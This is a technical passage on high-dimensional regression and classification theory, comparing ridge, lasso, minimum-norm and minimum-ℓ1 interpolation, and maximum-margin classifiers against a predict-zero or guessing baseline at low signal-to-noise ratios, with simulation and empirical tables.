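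Every exact fit predicts worse than zero when the SNR is below δ/(1 − δ), which is 1 at δ = 1/2 and 0.11 at δ = 0.1. If Xβ̂ = Xβ + ε, then X maps the error β̂ − β to the noise ε. The shortest vector that X maps to ε has an average squared length of σ²δ/(1 − δ) in the limit, so no exact fit can have a lower risk. *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (Wang, Donhauser and Yang, 2021) cites this bound from earlier work. At a higher SNR, an exact fit that suits the structure of β may predict better than zero even where minimum-norm least squares does not.

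### Why the lasso does not beat zero

Theorem 4 shows that, with probability approaching one, the lasso's Δ lies between two positive bounds that depend on the penalty, so no penalty makes the lasso better than predicting zero. Both bounds grow without limit as the penalty falls and shrink to zero as it rises, by which point the lasso has set practically every coefficient to zero.

Suppose the columns of X are perpendicular and each has squared length n. Least squares then estimates each coefficient separately, with independent noise of variance σ²/n. Ridge multiplies all the estimates by the same number, and a small enough positive multiple always predicts better than zero.

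The lasso moves every estimate towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any estimate smaller than this threshold to zero. When the true coefficients are much smaller than the noise, the estimates that remain nonzero are those with the largest noise. Raising the threshold leaves fewer nonzero estimates, but they are still mostly noise.

With n = p = 1,000, an SNR of 0.05 and Gaussian coefficients, the lasso beats zero on average only if its threshold is above roughly 4.2 standard errors. About one estimate in 20,000 is that large, so in most data sets the lasso selects no variables. Its best average gain is less than 0.001% of the null risk, while ridge gains 4.8%.

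Theorem 4, however, assumes Gaussian features. It also bounds the eigenvalues of their covariance, which rules out features whose variation comes mostly from a few common factors. Most importantly, it requires a standardised size that goes to zero, so a β with a few visible coefficients can have the same R² and fall outside the theorem.

Shen and Xiu also study the opposite extreme, where only one of n coefficients is non-zero and each is observed once with noise. If the non-zero coefficient is at most √(log n)/10 noise standard deviations, then with probability at least 1 − 1/√n, no penalty makes the lasso beat zero. Ridge beats zero at some penalty with probability at least one half. The ridge result is weak, because even a vector of pure noise has a positive inner product with β half the time, and a small enough multiple of it then beats zero.

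### Simulations

The main simulation has 500 observations and 300 features, so least squares does not interpolate the data. In one setting, about 60 coefficients are non-zero and the population R² is 5%. Over 1,000 data sets with penalties chosen by cross-validation, the median ridge fit had a Δ of −0.50, which corresponds to a risk about 4% below the null risk. The median lasso fit matched the null risk, and a quarter of the lasso fits had a risk at least 4.6% above it. When the R² was 50%, the median reduction from the null risk was about 69% for the lasso and 50% for ridge.

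Further runs kept the R² at 5% and concentrated the signal in fewer coefficients. The next table converts the median Δ into a change in risk as a share of the average null risk.

| Average number of non-zero coefficients | Standardised size | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.7 | 0 | −4.4% |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0 | −4.2% |
| 15 | 1.3 | −2.7% | −3.4% |
| 6 | 2.1 | −18% | −2.0% |

The lasso beats ridge in the last row, an exception to Shen and Xiu's summary that ridge continues to outperform the lasso in these runs. The six non-zero coefficients in that row are about two standard errors each, large enough for the lasso to find some of them. When Shen and Xiu lowered the R² to 2%, the lasso's advantage disappeared and the median fit of each method tied with predicting zero.

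They also tried nonlinear methods, but they have no theorem for these and call their interpretation of the results partly speculative. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. At an R² of 5%, the forest beat zero in more than half of the data sets and boosting mostly did not. The forest used all 300 features on average and boosting used about 28, which fits the idea that boosting selects features much as the lasso does. Small neural networks trained with a penalty on squared weights beat zero in most data sets, but they did markedly worse with a penalty on absolute weights.

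### Six economic data sets

Shen and Xiu then compared seven methods on real data:

- **Equity premium:** the yearly return of the US stock market from 16 predictors, with 57 forecasts.
- **Stock returns:** monthly returns of individual US stocks from 920 predictors, tested from 1987 to 2021.
- **Industrial production:** monthly US growth from 119 predictors, tested over 45 years.
- **Country growth:** GDP growth of 90 countries from about 60 features, with 100 random splits into halves.
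- **Murder rates:** 576 observations of US states with 284 features, with 104 splits.
- **Court rulings:** decisions on government seizure of property, with 312 observations, 138 features and 100 splits.

The table gives out-of-sample R² in per cent. Industrial production and court rulings appear twice, first against a constant and then against a stronger benchmark. The stronger benchmark is past growth for industrial production and a model with three covariates, including the constant, for court rulings.

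| Data | Ridge | Lasso | Least squares | Forest | Boosting | Network, squared penalty | Network, absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity premium | 0.80 | −12.19 | −81.08 | 1.30 | −14.21 | 1.41 | −10.31 |
| Stock returns | 0.19 | 0.10 | −1.25 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Industrial production | 15.29 | 15.40 | −1,375 | 25.04 | 16.44 | 16.94 | 19.09 |
| … past growth | 3.49 | 3.69 | −2,939 | 9.08 | 1.11 | 7.09 | 5.39 |
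| Country growth | 6.58 | −14.58 | −837 | 9.03 | 1.28 | 4.00 | 1.92 |
| Murder rates | 0.48 | −1.01 | −13,198 | −1.75 | −5.07 | 0.49 | −6.77 |
| Court rulings | 26.27 | 20.37 | −12,729 | 27.69 | 16.44 | 23.87 | 23.37 |
| … three covariates | 1.89 | −3.43 | −14,724 | 2.86 | −6.45 | 1.11 | −1.73 |

Least squares, using the minimum-norm solution when there are too few observations, predicts worse than the benchmark in every comparison. For murder rates, its squared error is about 133 times the benchmark's. Ridge beats the benchmark in all eight comparisons, and the lasso does so in four.

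Least squares clearly fails, but the evidence that ridge beats the benchmark is weaker than its consistent wins suggest. For murder rates, the standard deviation across splits is 0.84, larger than the average of 0.48, and 57 yearly forecasts are too few to distinguish 0.80% from chance. Most of the lasso's loss on country growth comes from a few extreme splits, and without them its figure is −0.56%.

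Ridge can predict better than the lasso even when most coefficients are zero, provided that the others are small. Shen and Xiu therefore disagree with economists who have taken ridge's better predictions as a sign that many features matter. When earlier researchers ran the lasso on murder rates, it selected no controls. We would expect that result if no control mattered, but also if many mattered a little.

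### When the lasso wins

Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, reach the same conclusion about ridge without assuming a distribution for the coefficients. They look for the estimator with the lowest worst-case risk when at most k coefficients are non-zero, k/p tends to zero, and the length of β is bounded. If the standardised size goes to zero, predicting zero is optimal to first order. Ridge is optimal to second order, even though nearly all the coefficients are zero, and it improves on predicting zero by a fraction δ·SNR of the null risk.

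The best method changes as the non-zero coefficients grow. If their standardised size increases, but more slowly than √log(p/k), the nearly optimal method is the elastic net, which penalises both absolute and squared coefficients. Above that rate, the optimal procedure switches between the lasso and best subset selection, which tries every set of k features. In simulations with 500 observations and 500 or 1,000 features, ridge did best when the signal was weakest, followed by the elastic net and then the lasso as the signal grew stronger. Shen and Xiu say that the elastic net also does worse than ridge, which is consistent with these results because the regime they study lies entirely at the weak end.

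Abadie and Kasy (2017), in *The Risk of Machine Learning*, compared ridge, the lasso and pretesting on a simpler problem, estimating many means from one noisy observation each. Pretesting keeps an estimate in full if it passes a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Ridge tends to do best when few true effects are zero, or when the non-zero ones are distributed smoothly around zero. Pretesting does well when many effects are zero and the rest are far from it. The lasso does best in between and is seldom much worse than the best method elsewhere. Each method did best in one of their three applications: ridge for the effect of places on children's later earnings, pretesting for the response of arms makers' share prices to conflicts, and the lasso for a wage equation.

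When the lasso wins, it wins because its choice of features depends on the response. *Sharp convergence rate of the estimation error of LASSO* (2026) contrasts this with ridge, which retains the directions along which the features vary most, whatever β is. According to *Which bridge estimator is optimal for variable selection?* (2017), the lasso's lead at low noise holds when the signal is sparse enough to be recovered exactly without noise. Otherwise, ridge can be better even at low noise.

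Subset selection can also work at low SNR if the analyst shrinks the coefficients of the selected features. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) describes a case with equally correlated relevant features in which this combination beats both the zero model and subset selection alone.

### Interpolation with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients

As its penalty goes to zero, the lasso approaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, or ℓ1 norm. With Gaussian features, this minimum-ℓ1 fit has exactly n non-zero coefficients, as *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) recounts. The version of boosting studied in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?* (Su, Li and Liu, 2026) also reaches this fit when run to the end. It repeatedly increases the coefficient of the feature most correlated with the current errors.

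This fit uses at most n coefficients to absorb the noise, whereas minimum-norm least squares spreads it over all p. On pure noise with isotropic Gaussian features, Su and colleagues find that the risk of this fit falls only in proportion to σ²/log(p/n) as p/n grows, compared with σ²n/p for minimum-norm least squares. At 50 coefficients per observation, these expressions equal 0.26σ² and 0.02σ². Stopping the boosting early avoids the slow rate.

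The minimum-ℓ1 fit can find a sparse signal. Wang, Donhauser and Yang prove that its risk is close to σ²/log(p/n) whatever the non-zero coefficients are, provided that there are few enough of them and p is much larger than n. One of their simulations uses 400 observations, up to 20,000 features and a single non-zero coefficient equal to 1. At 20,000 features and σ² = 1, where the SNR is 1, the formula gives a risk of about 0.26, while the risk of minimum-norm least squares is slightly above the null risk of 1. By the same formula, the minimum-ℓ1 fit at this size predicts better than zero at any SNR above about 0.26. It predicts far better than minimum-norm least squares even though its squared length is at least six times as large, so length alone does not determine which exact fit predicts better.

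The result depends on the features. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) constructs non-Gaussian features, based on random signs, for which the risk of the minimum-ℓ1 fit can grow without limit, but the example needs p to be exponentially large in n. In simulations by Wang, Donhauser and Yang at ordinary sizes, random-sign features gave nearly the same risk as Gaussian ones. *Foolish Crowds Support Benign Overfitting* (2021) proves that, for some strongly unequal feature variances, the minimum-ℓ1 fit is much worse than minimum-norm least squares even when β is sparse.

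The error curve of the minimum-ℓ1 fit can also descend three times, once before p = n and twice after. Li and Wei (2021), in *Minimum ℓ1-norm interpolators*, fix the SNR and the share of non-zero coefficients, and let p/n grow. Just past p = n, the risk falls, as it does for minimum-norm least squares. If the non-zero share is small enough, the risk then rises again before a final descent. This second rise likely occurs because the number of non-zero coefficients grows with p, and eventually there are too many to locate from n observations.

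In the final descent, the risk of the minimum-ℓ1 fit falls toward the null risk from above, so the fit predicts worse than the zero predictor at every sufficiently large p/n. This happens even at an SNR above 1, where minimum-norm least squares would do slightly better than the zero predictor. In Wang, Donhauser and Yang's analysis, the risk goes to zero instead because the number of non-zero coefficients stays small relative to n.

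## Correlated features and missing variables

The rule that minimum-norm least squares predicts worse than zero when |δ − 1| < 1/SNR holds for isotropic features. Correlated features leave the upper limit, δ = 1 + 1/SNR, unchanged, but the lower limit no longer applies. When δ < 1, an interpolating fit can predict better than zero at an SNR far below 1, or worse than zero at every SNR, depending mainly on whether β points along high-variance directions of the features.

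### The general formula

Any set of p correlated features has p perpendicular principal directions, and the features' components along these directions are uncorrelated. Let vⱼ be the variance of the features along direction j and βⱼ the component of β along it. The null risk is then N = Σvⱼβⱼ², and the SNR is N/σ².

For p > n, the risk depends on a number κ that solves

Σ vⱼ/(vⱼ + κ) = n.

Each term hⱼ = vⱼ/(vⱼ + κ) is the share of βⱼ that the fit retains on average. The shares add up to n because the fit projects β onto an n-dimensional space. The fit retains nearly all of the coefficient in directions with variance well above κ and almost none in directions with variance well below it. Ridge regression with penalty κ would retain the same shares if it had unlimited data, so κ acts as an implicit ridge penalty.

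Let D = Σhⱼ², and let M = Σvⱼβⱼ²(1 − hⱼ)² be the variance of the signal that the fit misses. The limiting bias and variance are

bias = M·n/(n − D),

variance = σ²D/(n − D).

Hastie and colleagues prove a version of these formulas with error bounds for finite n and p, and *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* gives them in nearly this form. The bias exceeds M because the missed signal remains in the training responses and acts as extra noise. In the isotropic case, every hⱼ equals δ and D is nδ, so the bias reduces to r²(1 − δ) and the variance to σ²δ/(1 − δ), as before.

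Setting the sum of bias and variance below N and rearranging gives the general condition for beating zero:

R² × (1 − M/N) > D/n.

The left side is the population R² reduced by the share of signal that the fit misses. The right side measures how much noise the fit passes on to new predictions. For isotropic features the condition becomes δ < 2 − 1/R², as before. If β lies in high-variance directions, M is close to zero and the condition only requires an R² above D/n, which can be very small.

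Suppose there are 100 observations and 1,000 features, and only one feature, with variance 1, carries any signal. *When predict can also explain* applies the formulas of Hastie and colleagues to this arrangement to study candidate sets of variables that contain the right one and extraneous noise. The variance of the other 999 features determines how strong the signal must be for minimum-norm least squares to predict better than zero.

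| Variance of each useless feature | R² needed to beat zero | SNR needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11% | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.11 |
| 10 | impossible | impossible |

In the last row, the shortest exact fit relies almost entirely on the high-variance useless features, because a small coefficient on them changes the fitted responses a lot. It keeps only about 1% of the useful coefficient. Rescaling the features therefore changes its predictions, even though the features contain the same information. Rescaling does not change the predictions of ordinary least squares with n > p.

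If the coefficients have no preferred direction, as when they are drawn independently with equal variances, Hastie and colleagues find behaviour qualitatively similar to the isotropic case.

### Junk features as a ridge penalty

The low-variance features in the first row of the table do something useful, and one can see exactly what by adding them on purpose. Take any regression with feature matrix X and append q columns of random numbers, each with mean zero and variance a/q, so that their total variance is a. Call the new columns Q. The minimum-norm fit to all the columns depends on the matrix

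XXᵀ + QQᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of QQᵀ is a sum of q squares that average a/q, so it approaches a as q grows. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of q products with mean zero, and its typical size is a/√q, which goes to zero. QQᵀ therefore approaches aI, and the coefficients on the original features approach

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + aI)⁻¹y.

This is the ridge solution with nλ = a. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2018) prove this limit in *Optimal ridge penalty for real-world high-dimensional data can be zero or negative*. The junk columns must be independent of one another, but they can depend on the original features or the responses.

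The complete fit still interpolates the training data. On those data, the junk features contribute QQᵀ(XXᵀ + aI)⁻¹y, which approaches a(XXᵀ + aI)⁻¹y, the vector of ridge residuals. These residuals include most of the noise. At a new point, the junk features take values unrelated to their training values, so their contribution is a sum of many small terms with random signs, which goes to zero as q grows. The predictions of the complete fit therefore approach those of ridge.

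In the running example with input (1, 2) and response 5, adding junk features with a total variance of 5 shrinks the fitted coefficients on the original features from (1, 2) to (1, 2)·5/(5 + 5) = (0.5, 1). The junk features fit the remaining 2.5 of the training response. With true coefficients (3, 1), the risk changes from 5 + σ²/5 to 6.25 + σ²/20, so the squared bias rises slightly and the variance falls to a quarter of what it was. The noise variance below which the fit beats the null risk of 10 rises from 25 to 75.

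Ridge with a good penalty beats predicting zero at every SNR, so an interpolating fit with enough junk features does too. The next table applies the general formula to 500 observations and 1,000 isotropic features at an SNR of 0.25. The junk features have a total variance of 4,000, which corresponds to the best ridge penalty, p/SNR.

| Junk features | Risk divided by null risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 |
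| 1,000 | 2.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.08 |
| 20,000 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 |
| no limit | 0.91 |

Twenty junk features for every real one are just enough here. With fewer, the junk coefficients add too much error at new points. The junk features' total variance also has to be about right, so an analyst who adds them still has to choose a penalty.

Kobak and colleagues checked their theorem by simulation with 64 observations, 50 correlated features and an SNR of 10. As they added junk features, the error rose, because the total number of features was approaching 64, then fell. With about 200 junk features, it was close to that of the best ridge fit. When they gave every junk feature a variance of 1, the total penalty grew with each addition and there was a best number to add. They call this an "arguably bizarre but viable" way to regularise.

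The theorem matters in practice because many real data sets already contain irrelevant features. If a few high-variance directions predict the response and thousands of low-variance ones don't, the low-variance directions act as a ridge penalty on the high-variance ones, but this penalty may be too large or too small.

### Latent factors

Measurement error is a more natural source of low-variance directions. In the latent-factor model of Hastie and colleagues, the response depends on d hidden variables, and each observed feature is a measurement of a mixture of those variables with its own independent noise. In their calculations and simulations with 20 hidden variables, the risk of the minimum-norm fit fell steadily as p increased past n and was lowest at the largest p.

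The argument used for junk features also gives the limit of the risk as p grows. Let ρ be the SNR of a feature as a measurement, which is the variance it gets from the hidden variables divided by the variance of its own noise. (Hastie and colleagues set ρ to 1.) Let Z be the matrix of hidden variables, uncorrelated and with variance 1, and suppose that the features cover them evenly. For very large p, XXᵀ is then close to a multiple of ZZᵀ + (d/ρ)I, so the minimum-norm fit on the features predicts like ridge regression on the hidden variables with nλ = d/ρ.

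The best penalty for that regression is d/SNR, and a penalty half that size is always enough to beat zero. With enough features, the interpolating fit therefore beats zero at every sample size if the SNR is at least ρ/2. Weaker signals require more data, but n > d/R² is sufficient, because ordinary least squares on the hidden variables would beat zero at that sample size and the implicit penalty can only improve it. This bound is the isotropic rule with the number of hidden variables, d, in place of the number of features, p. With 400 observations and 20 hidden variables, an R² just above 5% is enough, however many thousands of features there are.

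This is the strongest case for interpolation at low SNR, but its assumptions are demanding. The response must depend on the same few factors that make the features correlated. If it depends instead on variation specific to individual features, adding more features moves the fit's risk back towards the null risk.

### Contaminated responses, with and without a common factor

Werner's simulation, in which the training data contain outliers, can be used to compare the two situations. It includes independent features as well as features that share one common factor with ρ = 0.25. The nonzero coefficients are either Gaussian or uniform between 1 and 2. In one kind of contamination, Werner adds 100 to between 10% and 50% of the training responses and tests on clean data.

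The setup is simple enough that we can calculate how the interpolating fit compares with predicting zero. The table gives the fit's approximate expected risk divided by the null risk, for 5,000 features and uniform coefficients. "Shifted" means that 5 of the 50 responses are too high by 100.

| Features | Responses | SNR 0.1 | SNR 0.5 | SNR 2 | SNR 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | clean | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
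| Independent | shifted | 1.31 | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Common factor | clean | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Common factor | shifted | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

With independent features, the contamination matters more than the nominal SNR. Shifting a tenth of the responses by 100 adds 1,000 to the mean squared noise, while the signal variance is about 47. The effective SNR is then below 0.05, whatever the SNR on clean data, so the minimum-norm fit predicts worse than zero at every model size in the study, even at large p, where it beats the robust methods.

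With a common factor, the interpolating fit easily beats zero, even at an SNR of 0.1. All the relevant coefficients are positive, so their effects add up along the factor, which carries 83% of the signal. The fit only has to estimate one number from 50 observations, and the other directions absorb the noise and most of the contamination. If the coefficients are Gaussian instead, their signs are random and their effects largely cancel along the factor. On clean data, the fit then beats zero only if the factor carries more than about 28% of the signal at an SNR of 0.1, or more than about 6% at an SNR of 0.5.

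### Missing variables

Hastie and colleagues also study a misspecified model, in which the analyst observes only some of the relevant features. Suppose that all features are isotropic, and let f be the share of the signal variance from the observed features. The unobserved features contribute r²(1 − f) to the variance of the response. No estimator that uses only the observed features can predict this part, so it acts as noise.

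The limiting risk is that of the ordinary isotropic model with signal r²f and noise σ² + r²(1 − f), plus r²(1 − f) for the part of the signal that the observed features cannot predict. The risk of predicting zero includes the same last term, so it cancels in the comparison. The earlier conditions therefore hold with R² replaced by fR², the share of variance that the observed features explain. When n > p, least squares beats zero if n × fR² > p. When p > n, it beats zero if δ < 2 − 1/(fR²), which requires the observed features to explain more than half the variance. If the full set of features has an SNR of 1 or less, adding more of them can never meet this requirement.

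Missing variables change where the lowest error lies, because a new feature can bring new signal. Hastie and colleagues assume that the share of signal missing from the model falls as (1 + p/n)^(−a), where a larger a means that the first features carry more of the signal. If a is at most 1 + 1/SNR, no model with p < n beats predicting zero, since each added feature increases variance by more than it reduces the error from missing signal. If the SNR is also above 1, some models with p > n beat predicting zero, and the lowest risk is past the peak.

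When the SNR is 5 and a = 1, for example, the fit predicts better than always guessing zero once there are more than 2.75 features per observation. Its risk is lowest at about 5.3 features per observation, where it is 7.5% below the null risk. This heavily overparameterised model beats every smaller one, but it improves only slightly on using no model at all. Ridge with the best penalty lowers the risk to 17% below the null risk, at about 1.4 features per observation.

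If the observed and missing features are correlated, the observed ones can substitute for the missing ones. For Gaussian features, the coefficients of the observed features absorb the part of the missing signal that those features predict, and only the remainder becomes noise, so omitting a variable does little harm to prediction if others in the model predict it well.

### Benign overfitting

Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler asked in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020) when the risk of an interpolating fit can go to zero although the noise doesn't. Their answer uses two versions of effective rank. Order the variances from largest to smallest and set aside the first k. For the remaining directions, define

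rₖ = (sum of the remaining variances)/(largest remaining variance),

Rₖ = (sum of the remaining variances)²/(sum of their squares).

Both equal the number of remaining directions if these have equal variances, and both are smaller otherwise. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least a constant times n. Up to constants, the variance of the minimum-norm fit is

σ²(k*/n + n/Rₖ*)

whenever this is small. The first term is the cost of estimating the k* leading coefficients, as in an ordinary regression. The second is the cost of hiding the noise in the remaining directions, and it is small if there are far more of them than observations. The bias goes to zero if r₀, the effective rank of the full set of features, is small compared with n and the leading variance and the length of β stay bounded. Overfitting is benign when all three quantities, r₀/n, k*/n and n/Rₖ*, go to zero.

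Isotropic features fail the first condition whenever p exceeds n. The variance of the fit vanishes as p grows, but only because the whole fit shrinks to zero. The junk-feature construction is a benign case, in which a few high-variance directions carry the signal and a very large number of low-variance directions absorb the noise.

The theorem measures the risk relative to the noise, but whether the fit beats zero depends on its risk relative to the signal. Suppose there are 1,000 observations, ten high-variance features that carry all the signal, and another 100,000 low-variance features that carry none. The fit retains nearly all of the ten useful coefficients, and D/n is about 2%. The variance is 0.02σ², so the test error, noise included, is only 2% above the lowest that any method could reach. If the R² is 1%, however, the null risk is 0.01σ², half the risk of the fit. Predicting zero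 is then better, with a test error 1% above the minimum. At an R² of 5%, the fit predicts much better than zero.

Minimum-norm least squares can also predict worse than zero in the limit. If the SNR goes to zero faster than k*/n + n/Rₖ*, the fit's risk grows without bound relative to the null risk, even as it vanishes relative to the noise. A proof that overfitting is benign therefore doesn't show that the fit predicts better than zero when signals are weak.

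### When the best penalty is zero or negative

If low-variance directions already act as a ridge penalty, adding an explicit penalty may shrink the coefficients too much. A negative penalty can then undo part of the implicit one. It replaces s² in the denominator of the ridge solution with the smaller s² + nλ, which makes the coefficient vector longer. This makes sense only while nλ stays above minus the smallest nonzero s².

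The null estimator, which always predicts zero, is ridge regression with an infinite penalty. So if no positive penalty improves on the minimum-norm fit, predicting zero doesn't either.

Kobak and colleagues found such cases when predicting ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the best penalty in cross-validation was clearly positive. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements and close to the best for four others. In a simulation with 64 observations, an SNR of 10 and features that share a common factor, the best penalty turned negative at about 600 features.

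Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, showed that raising the penalty always lowers the variance, while its effect on the bias depends on how the coefficients align with the feature variances. When p exceeds n and the squared coefficients tend to be larger in high-variance directions, a positive penalty only adds bias, so the best penalty is negative if there is little or no noise. If the coefficients tend to be larger in low-variance directions, the best penalty is positive even without noise. As the noise grows, reducing variance matters more, and the best penalty becomes positive in either case. When n exceeds p, the best penalty is never negative.

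The latent-factor model gives a simple version of this switch. With very many features, the implicit penalty is d/ρ and the best total penalty is d/SNR, so the best explicit penalty is negative when the SNR is above ρ and positive when it is below. Whether a signal is weak enough to need extra shrinkage therefore depends on how noisy the features are. At an SNR of 0.5, the best explicit penalty is positive if ρ = 1 but negative if ρ = 0.1.

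*Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) replaces the strict ordering of Wu and Xu with a weaker condition that also covers cases such as a β halfway between the directions of highest and lowest variance. In that example, the best penalty is negative for some ratios of p to n when the noise variance is 0.01, and positive when it is 1. The condition requires a ratio that depends on the signal and the noise to exceed a second ratio that depends only on the feature covariance. The second ratio is always above 1, and the first falls towards 1 as the noise grows, so the condition fails when the noise is strong.

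The same paper shows that a change between training and test data can also make a negative penalty best, even with isotropic training features. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, removing two of the ten digits from the test set lowered the best penalty from 1.03 to zero, and removing three lowered it to −0.48.

*A Ridge Too Far* (Kim and Oh, 2025) uses "negative" to mean a reduction in a penalty that is already positive, not a penalty below zero. Its theorem gives conditions for a negative adjustment, but the total penalty can stay above zero. The paper also studies the opposite alignment from Kobak and colleagues, with much of the signal in low-variance directions that an excessive penalty suppresses. In its experiment with truly negative penalties, the test error was 0.152 at a penalty of −0.005, 0.150 at zero and 0.148 at 0.05, so the best choice was positive. The result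 supports lowering a penalty that is too high, but not interpolating when the signal is weak.

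## Classification and maximum-margin rules

Under squared error, an estimate that points in a useful direction can predict worse than zero because it is too long. When the task is to predict a label of +1 or −1 and each prediction is scored only as right or wrong, the estimate's length doesn't matter. The benchmark is then guessing, which is wrong half the time if the two labels are equally common. Predicting worse than zero has no real counterpart here, although the error can still come very close to 50%.

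### Guessing as the benchmark

A linear classifier predicts the sign of x·b for some coefficient vector b. Multiplying b by a positive number doesn't change any predicted sign, so the error depends only on the direction of b. Mai and Liao (2019) use this fact throughout their analysis in *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*.

The simplest model is a Gaussian mixture. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

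x = yμ + z,

where μ is an unknown vector of length r and z consists of p independent standard Gaussian numbers. The classes form two round clouds centred at μ and −μ, and the best linear rule is b = μ. A regression of the label on the features has a population R² of r²/(1 + r²), so the SNR is r².

Let φ be the angle between b and μ. The signed score y(x·b), divided by the length of b, is Gaussian with mean r cos φ and variance 1. The rule is wrong when the signed score is negative, so

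error = Q(r cos φ),

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds t. The error is 50% when b is perpendicular to μ and falls to Q(r) when they point the same way. At an SNR of 0.25 even the best rule is wrong 30.9% of the time, and at an SNR of 1 it is wrong 15.9% of the time.

A rule does worse than guessing only if it points more than 90° away from μ. With 500 observations, 1,000 coefficients and an SNR of 0.25, minimum-norm least squares fitted to the labels has a mean squared error of 1.68 on new labels, compared with 1 for predicting zero. The sign of its prediction is still right 54.7% of the time.

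This protection depends on balanced classes. The error formula does not depend on class proportions, because a rule through the origin has no offset to favour the more common label. If 70% of the labels are +1, always predicting +1 is wrong 30% of the time, and at an SNR of 0.25 the best rule through the origin is wrong slightly more often.

### The maximum-margin classifier

Training data are linearly separable if some b gives every training point a positive signed score. There are then usually many such b, just as there are many exact fits in an overparameterised regression. The maximum-margin classifier is the one whose boundary lies furthest from the nearest training point. If we scale b so that the nearest point has a signed score of 1, its distance from the boundary is 1/‖b‖. The largest margin therefore belongs to the b that solves

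minimise ‖b‖² subject to yᵢ(xᵢ·b) ≥ 1 for every i.

Minimum-norm least squares on the labels solves the same problem with equality constraints, because xᵢ·b = yᵢ means every signed score is exactly 1.

The two solutions can differ even with only two training points. Suppose the points, each multiplied by its label, are (1, 0) and (2, 1). The maximum-margin solution is b = (1, 0), with signed scores of 1 and 2. Least squares fits both scores to 1, which gives b = (1, −1) and doubles the squared length. Lowering the second score from 2 to 1 rotates b by 45°, even though the second point was already classified correctly. Points that lie exactly on the margin, such as (1, 0) here, are called support vectors.

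Analysts often arrive at the maximum-margin rule through logistic regression, which models the log-odds of the label +1 as x·b and chooses b to minimise the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(xᵢ·b))). On separable data this loss has no minimum, because doubling a separating b lowers every term. Gradient descent therefore increases the length of b without limit, but the direction of b converges to that of the maximum-margin rule.

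Each step adds the vectors yᵢxᵢ, weighted by 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ(xᵢ·b))). When the signed score yᵢ(xᵢ·b) is large, this weight is close to exp(−score), so a point with a score of 5 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of 10. This ratio increases as b grows, and eventually almost all of each step comes from the points nearest the boundary. The direction of b approaches a combination of those points with positive weights, and the only separating rule of that form is the maximum-margin one. *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis, 2020) builds on earlier proofs of this convergence. If the data are not separable, gradient descent converges to the ordinary logistic regression fit.

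### When the data are separable

With no signal, the labels are coin flips. Cover showed in 1965 that the probability that a rule through the origin separates n such points in general position equals the probability of getting fewer than p heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. This is exactly one half at n = 2p. With p = 1,000 coefficients, it is about 99% at n = 1,900 and under 2% at n = 2,100, so in large problems random labels are separable when n is below 2p and not when n is above it.

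A signal makes separation easier and moves the threshold to a larger n. Deng and colleagues derive it from a theorem that replaces a problem about a random matrix with a much simpler one about two random vectors. The resulting condition has a fairly intuitive reading. Consider a unit vector b whose cosine with μ is ρ. If b were otherwise unrelated to the training data, the signed scores would be rρ + G, with G standard Gaussian, and many of them would fall short of a required margin k. Let

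S₁(c) = the average of max(c − G, 0), and S₂(c) = the average of its square.

The total squared shortfall is then about n·S₂(k − rρ). The classifier can make it up by tilting b within the directions perpendicular to μ, and this can cover a total of about p(1 − ρ²). A margin of k is therefore achievable if some ρ satisfies

n·S₂(k − rρ) ≤ p(1 − ρ²).

Setting k = 0 gives the separability threshold. With no signal, half the scores are negative, so S₂(0) = 1/2. The best choice is then ρ = 0, and the condition becomes n ≤ 2p. With a signal, pointing b partly towards μ reduces the shortfall by more than it uses up, at least for small ρ. The next table gives the solutions for the mixture model.

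| SNR | Error of the best linear rule | Data separable up to n/p of about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 30.9% | 2.34 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 3.70 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 20.7 |

Least squares can fit the labels exactly only up to n = p, whatever the signal. Margin methods can fit them until n reaches 2p or later, because each point only has to fall on the correct side of the boundary, which is an inequality rather than an equation. With 1,500 observations and 1,000 coefficients, a logistic regression has zero training error, while a least-squares fit to the same labels has a residual at nearly every point.

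### The error of the maximum-margin rule

The same condition gives the test error. The maximum margin is the largest k for which any ρ works, and at that k only one ρ does. Writing c for k − rρ, this gives two equations:

δ·S₂(c) = 1 − ρ²,

ρ = δ·r·S₁(c).

In the first equation, the classifier uses its whole capacity to make up the shortfall. The second comes from setting the derivative with respect to ρ to zero, since the two sides of the condition just touch at the largest k. Substituting the second into the first leaves one unknown, c, which is easy to find numerically. The limiting error is Q(rρ).

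At an SNR of 0.25 and δ = 1/2, for example, c is 0.97 and ρ is 0.26. The margin is 1.10 and the error is Q(0.13), or 44.7%.

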